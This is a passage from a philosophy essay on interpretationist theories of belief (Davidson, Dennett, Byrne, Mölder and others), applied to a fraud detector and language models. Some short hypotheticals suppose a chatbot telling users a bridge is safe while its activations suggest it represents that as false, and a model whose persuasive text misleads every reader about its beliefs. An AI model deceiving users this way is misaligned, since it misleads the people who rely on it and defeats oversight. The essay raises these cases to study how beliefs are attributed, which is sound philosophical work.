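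Davidson replied that the talk of prediction was largely beside the point. Nobody can predict what a person will do from a list of their beliefs and desires without a theory of how these lead to action, and two people could accept the same list but use different theories. So Brown and Jones's different predictions do not prove that they attribute incompatible beliefs to Ella. Davidson also thought that Dennett had given no reason to deny that there are objective grounds for choosing between attributions that really conflict. On Curry's reading, Davidson held that any real difference between two interpretations affects how intelligible they make the person. Two ideal interpretations that really differed could then never be equally good, and two interpreters who really disagreed would have to accept that one of them had missed some evidence or reasoned badly.

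The fraud detector is a harder case for Davidson than Ella is. A and B predict the same flags and use the same theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, and the detector is perfectly rational on both accounts. Davidson could reply that the detector has no beliefs, since he thought only creatures that communicate have them. But the same trade-off could arise in a language model's answers and choices. He would then need a reason to expect that one account will always be more intelligible than the other.

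Davidson's reason is very general. He thinks people get the idea of being right or wrong from responding to one another and to a shared world, so if judgements about other people's beliefs are not objective, no judgements are. Even if this is correct, it establishes only that many questions about belief have objective answers, and Dennett needs only a few that don't.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. A thermostat, by contrast, has so few connections with the world that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to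 different equipment. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it. A fraud detector that can only flag payments is closer to the thermostat, so we should expect different interpretations to fit it equally well. Interpreters of a language model that answers questions about almost anything have a much longer message to decode. But the comparison assumes that the whole message is in one code, which may not be true of a model that answers differently in different contexts.

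Dennett also insisted that ties don't make belief relative. In *True Believers* he discusses people who contradict or deceive themselves, and says that there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. This is "not a surrender to relativism or subjectivism", he says, because it is an objective matter when and why there is no such fact. In the same essay he uses the word "interpretationism" for a view on which asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have style or talent, and the answer depends on what you are interested in. He thought it would be intolerable if a machine were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's, and he disowned that version of the view. (He did accept the label in a milder sense, because he thought that one can discern beliefs only by treating a system as a rational agent.)

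*Real Patterns* is less clear about whether disagreement shows indeterminacy or relativity. Dennett writes there that if two patterns are equally real, the choice between them is "up to the observer". This would be indeterminacy if neither Brown nor Jones could truly say that Ella had the disputed belief, and relativity if each could speak truly relative to a chosen pattern. Curry interprets Dennett as describing relativity.

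### Physical duplicates

If interpreters could choose freely between tied interpretations, two physically identical systems might end up with different beliefs. Suppose the bank runs two physically identical copies of the fraud detector in identical surroundings. An interpreter thinks A's and B's accounts are equally good, and adopts A's for one copy and B's for the other. If both verdicts are correct, one copy believes the payment is probably legitimate and the other believes it is probably fraudulent. This would violate supervenience, the principle that beliefs cannot differ without a physical difference in the believers or their surroundings.

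Byrne answers that the interpreter shouldn't choose, and should instead judge both copies indeterminate in the same respect. The interpreter then still treats duplicates alike, so indeterminacy doesn't threaten supervenience. Relativity doesn't threaten it either, as long as we keep the interpreter fixed. Both copies have a credence of 0.43 relative to A and 0.75 relative to B. They differ only if we interpret one copy relative to A and the other relative to B.

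Byrne's answer also suggests how A and B might stop disagreeing. If both came to think their accounts were equally good, both should say that the model's credence is indeterminate. But they may never think so if their values differ, because charity then gives each interpreter a reason to prefer the account on which the model shares that interpreter's values.

An outsider could still call this indeterminacy by accepting both ways of ranking the accounts and counting as determinately true only what is true on both. Byrne similarly says that a belief would be indeterminate if two acceptable choices of ideal interpreter disagreed about it. This policy is reasonable if everyone can agree on which interpreters are acceptable. But if A thinks that anyone with B's values is a bad interpreter, and B thinks the same about anyone with A's values, they will also disagree about which beliefs are determinate.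 To avoid relativity, the outsider needs a standard for choosing interpreters that doesn't depend on who is choosing.

### Two kinds of relativity

In Curry's parable, a priest and a deacon discuss a parishioner. They agree about what she thinks, feels and does. She attends mass every Sunday and professes her faith there, but she asks awkward questions and has told her Bible study group that she has doubts about Easter. The deacon relies on what she says and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. The priest regards thoughtful participation in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief, and says that she does believe in it. In Curry's view, both are right, because they have different conceptions of belief and she fits the priest's but not the deacon's.

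Curry calls this "intersubjective indeterminacy", but by the definitions above it is relativity, because the priest's and the deacon's attributions are each true relative to the person making them. He counts a belief that is vague in the same way from every point of view as intersubjectively determinate, but by the definitions above that belief is indeterminate.

Curry adopts a definition of relativism from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, on which a relativist about some subject claims to have discovered that truths about it "involve an unexpected relation to a parameter". Curry adds Boghossian's condition that no value of the parameter is more correct than the others. Motion is the standard example. A suitcase on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether it is really moving. In *Three Kinds of Relativism*,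 Boghossian distinguishes this idea from the idea that judgements about a subject can be only relatively true. He thinks the famous cases from physics illustrate the first idea well. People sometimes connect the second with faultless disagreement, in which two people really disagree but neither has made a mistake.

John MacFarlane's theory of assessment-sensitivity develops the idea of relative truth by making the truth of a claim depend on the situation of the person assessing it as well as that of the person who made it. Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, gives an example he considers bizarre. Normally, "It is raining" is true if it is raining where the speaker is. If it were instead true when it was raining where the assessor was, a remark made in rainy Glasgow would be true for a listener there and false for a listener on the phone from sunny Madrid.

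The two kinds of relativity have different consequences for A. Suppose A writes in the bank's records that the model considered the payment probably legitimate, and later acquires B's background knowledge. If belief is relative in Boghossian's sense, the entry describes the model relative to A's old background knowledge, so it is still true, and B could always have agreed with it. If attributions of belief are assessment-sensitive, the entry makes a single claim, which A was right to assess as true earlier but must now assess as false, so A should withdraw it.

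Curry explicitly rejects assessment-sensitivity, and his view of the deacon fits this. If the deacon adopted the priest's conception of belief, he would be right to say that the parishioner believes in the resurrection. Curry holds that the deacon's earlier statement that she didn't would also have been right, even though nothing about her has changed. On MacFarlane's account, the deacon would have to take that statement back.

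Assessment-sensitivity preserves the impression that the priest and the deacon disagree, since one accepts the very claim that the other rejects. But Wright notes that it is hard to say what such a claim could be, or whether people in different situations who both accept it really agree. Curry avoids that problem, but once his priest and deacon have spelled out what they mean, they can disagree only about which conception of belief to use.

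## Byrne's account: the verdict of one ideal interpreter

A and B could go on disagreeing about the fraud detector without making belief relative, as long as the verdict of some better interpreter settled the matter. Each of them would be wrong wherever they departed from it. Byrne stated this view in 1998 more exactly than its supporters had, and then rejected it. In his formula,

*x* believes that *p* if and only if an appropriately informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to *x*.

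The Ideal Interpreter is an idealized human being, with better information and fewer failings than any real one. On the view Byrne has in mind, every sentence of this form is true a priori, so we can know it by thinking about what belief is, without studying any particular believer. He finds the view in Dennett and in Davidson, who wrote that what "a fully informed interpreter could know" about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. He doesn't find it in Lewis, whose account could do without its all-knowing interpreter. Byrne's objections are to relying on the interpreter, who is essential to his formula.

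### Judgement-dependence

Byrne calls a concept judgement-dependent if it is a priori that the concept applies exactly where our best opinion says it does. Most concepts don't meet this condition. If the best geologists are right about where there is oil, that is due to their skill, not to the concept of oil. We can't define our best opinion as whatever opinion is correct, because that would make every concept judgement-dependent. The Ideal Interpreter therefore has to start without any knowledge of what the subject believes. At the outset, she may know which payments the fraud detector flagged and how its developers trained it, but not that it started with a credence of 0.2.

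Byrne's parallel account makes moral goodness judgement-dependent if it is a priori that something is good exactly when the Impartial Observer would judge it good. Goodness then depends on judgement without being relative, because anyone who disagrees with the Observer is mistaken. We can stipulate that the Observer is an idealization of human beings as they actually are. Then, if the Observer would condemn duels, duels would have been bad even if history had led everyone to admire them.

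Byrne's formula for belief can have both of these features. If the Ideal Interpreter would agree with A about the fraud detector, B is wrong, whatever B's values are. If human beings had developed different habits of interpretation, the detector's credence would have been the same. The relativism objection then fails at premise 2, because the best interpretation no longer depends on what A or B knows.

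The formula does not reduce belief to anything else, since it links what a subject believes to the judgment of an interpreter who forms beliefs of her own. Byrne concludes that it can't explain what constitutes the facts about belief. That is a limitation for anyone who wanted interpretationism to explain how there come to be believers, but it doesn't matter to the dispute between A and B, who only need a verdict.

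### The Homely Interpreter and the Radical Interpreter

Dennett and Davidson idealize different interpreters. Byrne calls Dennett's ideal the Homely Interpreter, who follows the rules ordinary people tacitly follow when they work out what someone believes, but never misapplies them, loses concentration or gets the physical facts wrong. She also has all the evidence ordinary people would consider relevant, including blinking and reddening ears. Byrne imagines her at home, watching films of the subject from hidden cameras. She has to watch because nobody knows how to apply our everyday methods to a purely physical description. It would be like trying to tell whether a painting is beautiful from a list of its patches of colour.

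Davidson's Radical Interpreter is more like a scientist in an utterly strange land. Her data are of the kind "this system produced the words 'es regnet' while it was raining". Because someone could write all these data down for her, she never has to meet the subject. (Byrne points out that Davidson also tells her which sentences the subject holds true. This is a puzzling exception, because holding a sentence true is itself an attitude much like belief.)

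It is not obvious which ideal interpreter is the right one for an AI system. Chalmers distinguishes explaining a system to ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, from explaining it to researchers. A Homely Interpreter of a chatbot would read its conversations with perfect attention but would probably ignore its activations, because most people don't treat activations as evidence about belief. An idealized researcher would study them closely.

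Byrne's formula permits either choice. He notes that an interpreter may need to know some inner facts, and discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke. A human body has no brain, and a computer on Mars controls it by looking up what a typical human would do in each situation in a vast list. Peacocke denies that the body has beliefs. Byrne finds that debatable, and thinks the distance to Mars is a distraction, since the same computer could sit inside the skull. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that a chatbot runs in a distant data centre, though it might matter whether it works from a list.

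### Strange believers

Byrne's first objection applies only to the Homely Interpreter. A believer could give off rays that confuse anyone observing him. We can't simply ask what she would conclude without the rays, because certain beliefs might produce them by a law of nature, and without them he would believe something else. Other believers could be too small to see. Another could have astonishingly sharp senses and excellent evidence that nobody is observing him. If the Homely Interpreter observed him, he would notice and change his mind, so she could never discover his belief that nobody is observing him.

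One repair is to apply the formula only to subjects whom the Ideal Interpreter is actually interpreting. Byrne replies that this leaves out everyone else, and that the Ideal Interpreter would still misread the believer with the rays.

The sharp-eyed believer is less troubling when the believer is an AI system. An interpreter can record a language model's activations and study them later, without revealing her presence in the prompt. If the model believes that nobody will examine the conversation, she can attribute that belief to the model and add that the belief is false.

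The rays are harder to deal with. Suppose a model writes so persuasively that every human reader misjudges what it believes. Byrne thinks the Radical Interpreter is safe from the rays because she can work from a description, far away from the subject. But a description of a language model's behavior consists largely of the text it produces, so she would have to read the misleading text too. We could stipulate that no text can mislead her, but this comes close to defining her as someone who gets the answer right.

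### The forgotten rabbit

Byrne's next objection applies to both interpreters. You are walking alone through a forest, thinking about philosophy, and you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You give no sign of having seen it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. For a moment, you believed that there was a rabbit ahead. But you behaved exactly as you would have if you had missed it, so an interpreter who knows only what you did will at best be undecided about whether you had the belief. If you later say sincerely that you saw no rabbits, she may even conclude that you didn't.

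Byrne says that even if an interpreter looked inside your brain and saw that a light bulb marked "rabbit" had lit up, it would not be a priori that the interpreter could tell from this what you believed. He thinks the belief is real partly because it could have affected what you did. If you had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, you would have reported seeing the rabbit. The interpreter therefore needs to know what you would have done in situations that never arose. Byrne calls this the problem of actuality.

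We could give her a huge list of such facts, as long as it did not mention your beliefs. But Byrne objects that she would then no longer resemble an ordinary person or an anthropologist, who know such facts only as far as observation can support them. If the case for interpretationism rests on how such people interpret one another, it gives us no reason to trust an interpreter so unlike them.

Researchers can often find out what an AI system would have done in other circumstances by rerunning it. Suppose a language model summarizes a long document and leaves out a rabbit that the document mentions once. If the researchers have saved the model and the prompt, they can run it again to the same point and then ask about rabbits, or tell it that a hunter is looking for one. They can describe the results as text, without assuming anything about the model's beliefs. This gives the interpreter much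 of the evidence she lacked in the forest.

Reruns leave the interpreter with some open questions. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. The walker had an occurrent thought about the rabbit. If the model answers the hunter correctly, it may have registered the rabbit when it first processed the document, or it may only have picked the rabbit out of the prompt when the question came. We can't tell which from its answer alone. The interpreter also has to decide which of the endless possible reruns would fairly test what the model already believed, and which would change its beliefs or lead it to play a part. Finally, reruns can't settle every dispute, since A's and B's accounts both fit every flag the fraud detector could raise.

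An interpreter with millions of these results would still be an idealized human being in one sense. Researchers such as Smolin and Wilder already put many questions to a model about the same case, and she only needs more time and attention than they have. Byrne already gives the Homely Interpreter unlimited concentration. But she is now an idealized researcher, and an argument from our everyday practice of interpreting people no longer supports her verdicts. Also, because nobody can rerun a human being, an interpretationist would have to use one standard for machines and another for people, or imagine an interpreter of people with knowledge that no one could gather. Reruns make the problem of actuality much less serious in practice for AI, but they don't solve it for an a priori claim about all believers.

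### The problem of language

We express many of our beliefs in words, so the interpreter has to understand the subject's language. If we gave her this understanding, we would also be giving her facts about the subject's beliefs. Yet Byrne sees little hope of showing that an idealized version of himself, placed in China, must be able to learn Chinese by everyday methods.

The Radical Interpreter's methods are better suited to the task, but Byrne finds no clear argument in Davidson that she must succeed. He constructs one from Davidson's claim that language is essentially social. Other people can know what a speaker's words mean, and their knowledge ultimately rests on observing behaviour. So anyone should be able to learn a language by observing someone who speaks it.

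Byrne finds several gaps in this argument. When we observe people, we see them asserting and asking things, not only making noises. We know from experience that human beings can learn the languages they speak, but the argument doesn't establish this a priori. And even if the Radical Interpreter could learn a language from some of its speakers, she might be unable to learn it from the speaker whose beliefs she is investigating, who may hardly ever talk.

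The fraud detector hardly talks at all, whereas a language model will answer as many questions as the interpreter has time to ask, usually in a language she knows. But when she assumes that it means by its words what she means by them, she has already begun to interpret it. When the fraud detector answered "75%", A took the answer to be a distorted report of a credence of 0.43.

Byrne accepts that we could build knowledge of the subject's language into the interpreter without making the formula trivial. He sets this version aside because it is weaker than what Dennett and Davidson claim. The concession seems reasonable for a chatbot that writes English, but it doesn't help with a system whose language we can't learn. Byrne observes that, because the Ideal Interpreter is an idealized human being, the view seems to imply that no believer could speak a language humans can't interpret. Davidson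 argued for that conclusion. But if AI systems developed their own code and it was too complex for us to interpret, it would be surprising if we could know a priori that they had no beliefs they could express only in that code.

### A weaker formula

Most of these cases show only that the interpreter might miss a belief. Byrne therefore considers a weaker claim, that *x* believes that *p* if the Ideal Interpreter would attribute the belief. This claim allows the interpreter to miss some of *x*'s beliefs, but *x* must have every belief she attributes.

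Suppose someone looks at a cup on a table, says there is a cup there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. The interpreter will naturally attribute the belief that there is a cup on the table. But the person might think the cup is an illusion and be pretending to be fooled by it. This is unlikely, but the interpreter has to rule it out if her attribution is to guarantee that the person has the belief. To do that, she needs to know what the person would have done in other circumstances, so the problem of actuality arises again.

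Reruns are more useful here than in the rabbit case. If a chatbot talks about a cup because a user has asked it to join in a story, the interpreter can remove the request, raise the stakes or ask it directly, and see whether it still says there is a cup. She only has to confirm the beliefs she attributes, not find every belief the system has. Even so, a system that passes a finite number of tests might fail the next one.

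On Byrne's last and weakest version, something has a mind if the Ideal Interpreter would judge that it does. He compares this with Alan Turing's proposal that a machine is thinking if it can convince a human questioner that it is, and he doubts that anyone could find a convincing counterexample. But he suspects that the version appeals to us because other people are such clear examples of beings with minds. A language model is not a clear example. The version also would not help A and B, who already agree that the fraud detector has beliefs and want to know which ones.

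### Poslajko's dilemma

Krzysztof Poslajko turns Byrne's criticism into a dilemma about whether the interpreter is ordinary or ideal. If she is an ordinary person, whatever she attributes is true, so people can never be wrong about what someone believes. The fraud detector would have a credence of both 0.43 and 0.75, because A attributes the first and B the second. If she is ideal, her methods become "so disconnected from the ordinary process of interpretation" that the theory is useless.

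It is hard to see how an interpretationist could accept the first option, but the second may not be so bad. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and “Canonical” Ascriptions*, argues that an ordinary attribution can be true because it matches the one an ideal interpreter would make, even if the person who made it had much weaker grounds. He compares this with a theory of truth often credited to Charles Peirce, on which a statement is true if we would accept it at the ideal end of inquiry. We haven't reached that end, but we may already believe many of the things we would believe there. Similarly, a customer who has never heard of a likelihood ratio could correctly guess that the detector was only being careful.

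Jackman's own doubt about the ideal interpreter is more serious. If no set of rules fully captures what it is to be rational, there may be no fact about which interpretation fits all the evidence best. "The ideal interpreter's verdict", like "the best novel ever written", may then not pick out any one thing. If so, the problem is that the ideal interpreter may not give one answer, rather than that she is too remote from us.

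Some interpretationists avoid the dilemma. Curry (2021) makes belief depend on an interpreter's conception of belief in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, so the interpreter can still be wrong about whether someone fits that conception.

### Mölder's canonical ascriptions

Bruno Mölder looks for a standard between the ordinary and the ideal. According to a definition that Jackman quotes from Mölder's 2010 book *Mind Ascribed*, someone has a belief if it is canonically ascribable to them. A canonical ascription comes close to the greatest possible coherence with four kinds of evidence, and would not need revision if someone actually made it. The evidence consists of the subject's behaviour, the stimuli that affect it, its background (including its history, dispositions and language community) and the other mental states ascribable to it. A careless guess doesn't meet this standard,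 so people can make mistakes. But an ordinary person can meet it, because the ascription only has to come close to the greatest possible coherence.

Poslajko replied that this is no longer interpretationism. Nobody has to make the ascription, so it is unclear what interpretation contributes. He gave the example of boulders, which are rocks more than 25.6 centimetres across. We chose that threshold, but no one would say that our interpretations create boulders.

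In *Belief*, a 2025 response to Poslajko, Mölder answers that applying the word "belief" takes something different from applying the word "boulder". Once we have fixed the meaning of "boulder", we only need to measure the rock. With "belief", we still have to fit varied evidence into a coherent whole, which takes a skill that nobody can fully write down as rules. Mölder therefore thinks we can't remove the interpreter from the account. He also thinks that having a belief is nothing more than being correctly describable as having it, so the possibility of a canonical ascription is enough to constitute the belief.

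This is a good answer for human beings, at least for now, but it may be less secure for AI systems. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a program would keep a running record of the most relevant things an AI system believes and wants. If such a program worked well, finding out what a model believed might become more like measuring a rock. Mölder could reply that researchers would need their own skill as interpreters to check that the program worked.

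A and B create a different difficulty, because both of their accounts may be coherent enough to count as canonical. In a passage that Jackman quotes, Mölder says we can then allow that the subject has all the states that canonical ascriptions give it, and that its beliefs are not indeterminate. But the fraud detector would then have two credences, 0.43 and 0.75, in the same proposition. This is possible on Mölder's view, since he doesn't require believers to be consistent. However, neither A nor B attributed an inconsistency, and mixing their accounts spoils the explanation that each one gives. A detector with A's credence of 0.43 and B's equal costs would let the payment through, but the real detector flags it. Mölder could say that each credence is canonical only in combination with the costs from the same account, but he would still have to say which combination the detector has.

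### Whose canon applies to AI?

Whether an ascription needs revision also depends on who is reviewing it. Mölder (2018), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, imagines a community whose members explain one another's actions by states of an immaterial soul. Many of their ascriptions will need revision if we judge them by our own everyday psychology, because we don't believe in souls, but the same ascriptions can be canonical if we judge them by theirs. Mölder accepts that interpretation is relative to the everyday psychology behind it and that there may be no privileged viewpoint. But he thinks he can avoid total relativism by preferring the everyday psychology that lets us make more canonical ascriptions.

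Real communities also differ in how they explain what people do. The introduction to Studia Semiotyczne's *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a collection of papers on a book by Poslajko, describes Annemarie Kalis's argument that philosophers have paid too much attention to Western ways of talking about belief. For AI, another question is whether users or researchers should set the standard. Suppose a chatbot consistently tells its users that a bridge is safe, but its activations follow a pattern that researchers have otherwise found only when it says things it represents as false. Users who know it only from conversation would say it believes the bridge is safe, and the researchers would disagree.

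Mölder allows neuroscience to add new terms to everyday psychology and to influence how we apply some old ones. But he thinks that if scientists used criteria they could check only with special equipment, ordinary people would feel that the scientists had stopped talking about belief. Probes are special equipment, so his view seems to favour the users. Chalmers, by contrast, expects that we may need to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories to explain AI systems well. Users might come to accept what probes reveal as evidence of insincerity, much as they might accept a leaked diary, and this would bring the two standards closer together. Until then, the canon doesn't determine which group is right about the bridge.

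Mölder's preference for the psychology that allows more canonical ascriptions doesn't obviously help. Users who credit a chatbot with moods, loyalties and opinions will make more ascriptions than an engineer who credits it with a few probabilities, and many of these may need no revision by the users' own standards. Counting ascriptions would then favor the users only because they ascribe more freely. It also would not decide between A and B, since each ascribes one credence and one set of costs wherever the other does.

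### When two acceptable ideal interpreters differ

Byrne's formula mentions a single Ideal Interpreter but doesn't specify whom to idealize. Suppose we give A and B unlimited attention and all the relevant physical facts, and correct every slip in their reasoning. If their values still differ, charity may lead them to attribute different costs, and so different credences, to the detector.

If both are acceptable choices of Ideal Interpreter, Byrne would count the detector's credence as indeterminate. An ordinary interpreter is still wrong on this view if they deny something that all the acceptable ideal interpreters agree on. But the view avoids relativity only if the same ideal interpreters are acceptable no matter who is asking.

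Poslajko likewise thinks that relativity does not follow directly from indeterminacy. He suggests that when an attribution is neither objectively true nor objectively false, people with different conceptions of belief may each be justified in following their own. In his view, the claim that each attribution is true relative to the person who makes it needs a further argument. This is right, but someone who says that the detector's credence is indeterminate must also defend their list of acceptable interpreters.

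Tying the Ideal Interpreter to human beings as they actually are does not give us the list of acceptable interpreters. It stops the facts about belief from varying with what human beings might have been like, but A and B are both actual human beings, as are the chatbot's users and the researchers who study it. We could accept an idealized version of every actual human interpreter. The list would then be the same for everyone, but one stubborn eccentric could make almost any belief indeterminate. A shorter list would leave more beliefs determinate, but we would have to justify excluding people, unless full information and sound reasoning would bring them to agree anyway.

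## Would ideally informed interpreters converge?

If A and B would agree about the fraud detector once they knew all the facts and had corrected all their mistakes, it wouldn't matter which of them we idealized. But interpreters can agree about different things. They converge on predictions if they come to expect the same behaviour from the system, on attributions if they come to credit it with the same beliefs, and on a standard if they come to agree about what makes one attribution better than another.

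A and B already make the same predictions, down to the exact flags, but they still attribute different credences. Interpreters who share a standard could also attribute different beliefs, if two attributions met that standard equally well. And if one interpreter wants to predict the model while another wants to make it look rational, they could agree about one payment for different reasons and then disagree about the next.

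### Evidence of belief, or what belief consists in

Suppose that ideal interpreters did converge on attributions. Ten thermometers that give the same reading are good evidence of the temperature, but the temperature doesn't consist in their agreement, and they could all be wrong. An interpretationist has to think of interpreters differently from thermometers. Wright, in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, illustrates the choice with the claim that something is red if and only if normal observers in normal conditions would see it as red. He credits Mark Johnston with two readings of this claim. On one, people's responses make the thing red, and a normal observer is simply one who sees as most people do. On the other, people detect a redness that was there anyway, and a normal observer is one whose ability to detect red works properly.

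We can read "a system believes that *p* if and only if ideally informed interpreters would converge on attributing that belief" in the same two ways. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner states can treat the interpreters' agreement as evidence of those states. For an interpretationist, the agreement must be part of what makes the attribution true, so if the interpreters never agreed, they would not have missed some further fact about whether the system believes that *p*.

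Agreement among real people is only a rough guide to whether ideal interpreters would agree. Curry cites Tad Zawidzki's argument that imitation, teaching and pressure to conform make people more alike in their beliefs and in their ideas of what it is to have a belief. Curry also cites Shannon Spaulding's argument that intelligent, well-meaning people with the same evidence still often disagree profoundly about what someone believes. None of these people is an ideal interpreter, so their disagreements don't show that ideal interpreters would disagree. But if people mostly agree about one another because they all learned the same habits, their agreement is little evidence of whether they would agree about a system that learned differently.

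### Triangulation in a shared world

Davidson expects interpreters to agree because they live in the same world and respond to one another. In *Externalisms*, he imagines watching a lioness stalk a gazelle. He takes her to be attending to the gazelle, but only because the gazelle catches his own attention. If a second lioness joins the hunt, he can look for whatever makes both animals change course at the same times and places, so he depends less on his own choice. Davidson calls this triangulation, because two lines of sight meet at one object. He thinks all thought requires a triangle of this kind, in which two creatures respond to an object and to each other's responses. Without it, nothing would determine which of a thought's many causes the thought was about, and a creature could not grasp the difference between being right and being wrong.

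A and B form a triangle with the detector, since each observes both the detector and the other's reactions to it. This is why, on Curry's reading, Davidson thought interpreters who disagree must accept that one of them has made a mistake. But people can accept that a question has one answer without agreeing what it is, and they can be wrong that it has only one. Davidson admits that his simple model doesn't suggest "where the norm lies" when two creatures respond differently. He wants the model only to make sense of there being a norm.

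Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, doubts that we need a second creature even for that. Someone who takes a shape on a hillside for a man, walks closer and finds a small withered tree can learn about error without anyone else. Ludwig also concludes that triangulation does little to settle what a thought is about, because two creatures' responses usually have many causes in common. If two banks' detectors flag the same payments, the common cause could be theft, the unusual spending that tends to go with theft, or the database entries that record the spending.

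Triangulation would not resolve the disagreement between A and B even if it settled what the detector was responding to, because they already agree about that. They disagree about whether the detector flags a payment because it considers fraud likely or because it treats a missed fraud as especially bad, and no object in their shared surroundings would settle which.

### Merging of opinion

Probability theory offers a more exact argument for convergence. Suppose that two interpreters are considering the hypothesis that a chatbot really believes a certain bridge is safe. One gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. They put ten questions to the chatbot, and each answer is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, whatever the earlier answers were. By Bayes's rule, each answer doubles the odds, so after ten answers

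new odds = old odds × 2¹⁰ = old odds × 1,024.

The doubter's odds go from 9 to 1 against the hypothesis to about 114 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 0.991. The other interpreter's odds go from 9 to 1 in favour to 9,216 to 1 in favour, or about 0.9999. The gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 0.8 to less than 0.01.

Now suppose that the hypothesis and its rival predict exactly the same answers. Each answer then multiplies the odds by 1, so the interpreters stay at 0.1 and 0.9 however many answers they see. A and B are in this position. If A gives A's account a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, the bank's entire record of flags will leave the gap at 0.8, although both will still predict the flags equally well.

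David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about merging in 1962. In the version given by QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, *P* and *Q* are two people's probabilities for an endless stream of data that both of them observe. Their opinions merge if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero as they see more data. If *Q* gives zero probability to every event to which *P* gives zero probability, then *Q* gives probability 1 to merging. If the reverse condition also holds, both people can be certain that their opinions will merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, say more simply that the two people must agree on which events are possible.

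This condition requires more than agreement about which finite runs of flags are possible. Suppose one interpreter is certain that the detector flags each payment independently with a probability of 20%, and another is certain that the figure is 50%. Both think that any finite run of flags could happen. But each is certain about the share of payments that the detector will flag in the long run and rules out the share that the other expects, so *d*ₙ stays at 1 forever. If each gave the other's figure even a 1% chance, their opinions would merge.

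Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates two people whose initial probabilities for heads are 0.11 and 0.89, when the coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by about 0.01, but *d*ₙ, which compares their forecasts of the whole future, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. The bank's engineers could settle for agreement about the near future most of the time, and *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives weaker conditions under which people reach it.

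The theorem is a good reason to expect open-minded interpreters to converge on predictions. It doesn't apply to attributions that make no difference to the data, and when interpreters have only some of the relevant data, sharing evidence can even increase their disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that this can happen to rational people. It happens when two people disagree about whether the evidence is more likely if a hypothesis is true or if it is false.

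For example, suppose that A and B both start with a probability of 0.5 for each account of the detector. A thinks it 90% likely that the developers weighted the training penalty, whichever account is right, and B thinks it 10% likely. The detector then reports a 75% chance of fraud for a payment with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the developers weighted the penalty, A's account predicts a report of 75% and B's predicts 92%. If they didn't, A's account predicts 43% and B's predicts 75%. The same report therefore raises A's probability for A's account to 0.9 and lowers B's probability for it to 0.1.

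If the developers confirmed that they had weighted the penalty, both interpreters would accept A's account, given these assumptions. But even unlimited shared evidence doesn't always lead people to agree. Nielsen and Stewart relax Blackwell and Dubins's condition slightly and prove that a rational person must then be certain only that the two will either reach consensus or polarize.

All these calculations treat "A's account is right" as a hypothesis that is true or false however anyone interprets the evidence. An interpretationist can't assume this when two accounts fit all the evidence, because on that view an account is right only if it is the best one. Whether A and B converge on attributions then depends on how they rank the two accounts.

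### Choosing a standard

Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that interpreters applying charity judge both truth and rationality from their own standpoint. Full information would make A's and B's factual beliefs converge, but A and B could still have different values or different ways of learning from evidence.

Wright raises a similar problem for Peirce's idea that the truth is what all rational enquirers would eventually agree on. If what you ought to believe depends on what you already believe, we can expect agreement only among people who start "with the same baggage". Wright suspects that the problem affects rather little of what we regard as factual, because people may not be free to start with just any background beliefs. But it affects interpretation more than most subjects, because the interpreter's background influences both the evidence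 for an answer and the standard for judging it.

The two aims of charity can also conflict. Ludwig notes that an interpreter can sometimes treat a speaker as more rational only by attributing more mistaken beliefs to her. A and B face this choice with the fraud detector. Half of the payments in its training data were fraudulent, but only 20% of the bank's payments are. B says the detector starts with a credence of 0.5, which is rational for an agent that has seen only the training data. A says it starts with 0.2, which is correct for the bank. A and B can both know these figures and still disagree about whether it matters more to interpret the detector as rational or as right. They may also weigh simplicity differently.

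Philosophers who defend interpretationism haven't settled on a standard either. According to Siantonas's *Knowledge and Content* (2023), Robert Williams thinks we should interpret agents as maximally rational, while Timothy Williamson thinks we should interpret them as knowing as much as possible. Siantonas prefers the interpretation on which an agent is best disposed to know. Suppose we could interpret a traveller as believing either the timetable boards or the conversations of station staff. Siantonas says we should choose the boards because relying on them is the better way to gain knowledge, even if they are sometimes wrong.

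Siantonas argues for this standard by testing all three on unusual cases, such as brains in vats. Such arguments might eventually lead to agreement, but they rely on judgements about which interpretation of each case is most plausible, and people with different conceptions of belief may judge differently.

### Idealizing until everyone agrees

One could say that interpreters who differ in their values or standards are not yet ideal. If a missed fraud really is four times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal interpreter would know this, and an idealized B would adopt A's view. We can always make the interpreters agree by adding requirements like this one to our definition of an ideal interpreter.

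But we need a reason for each requirement other than the agreement it produces. We have one for giving the interpreters more data and correcting their arithmetic, since anyone trying to find something out would want both. If we also require them to put truth before rationality, we have chosen A's credence of 0.2 over B's, and their agreement reflects our choice. It would be worse to define an ideal interpreter as someone whom nothing prevents from detecting beliefs. Ideal interpreters would then agree by definition wherever there was a belief to detect, but we would be assuming the facts about belief that their agreement was supposed to explain.

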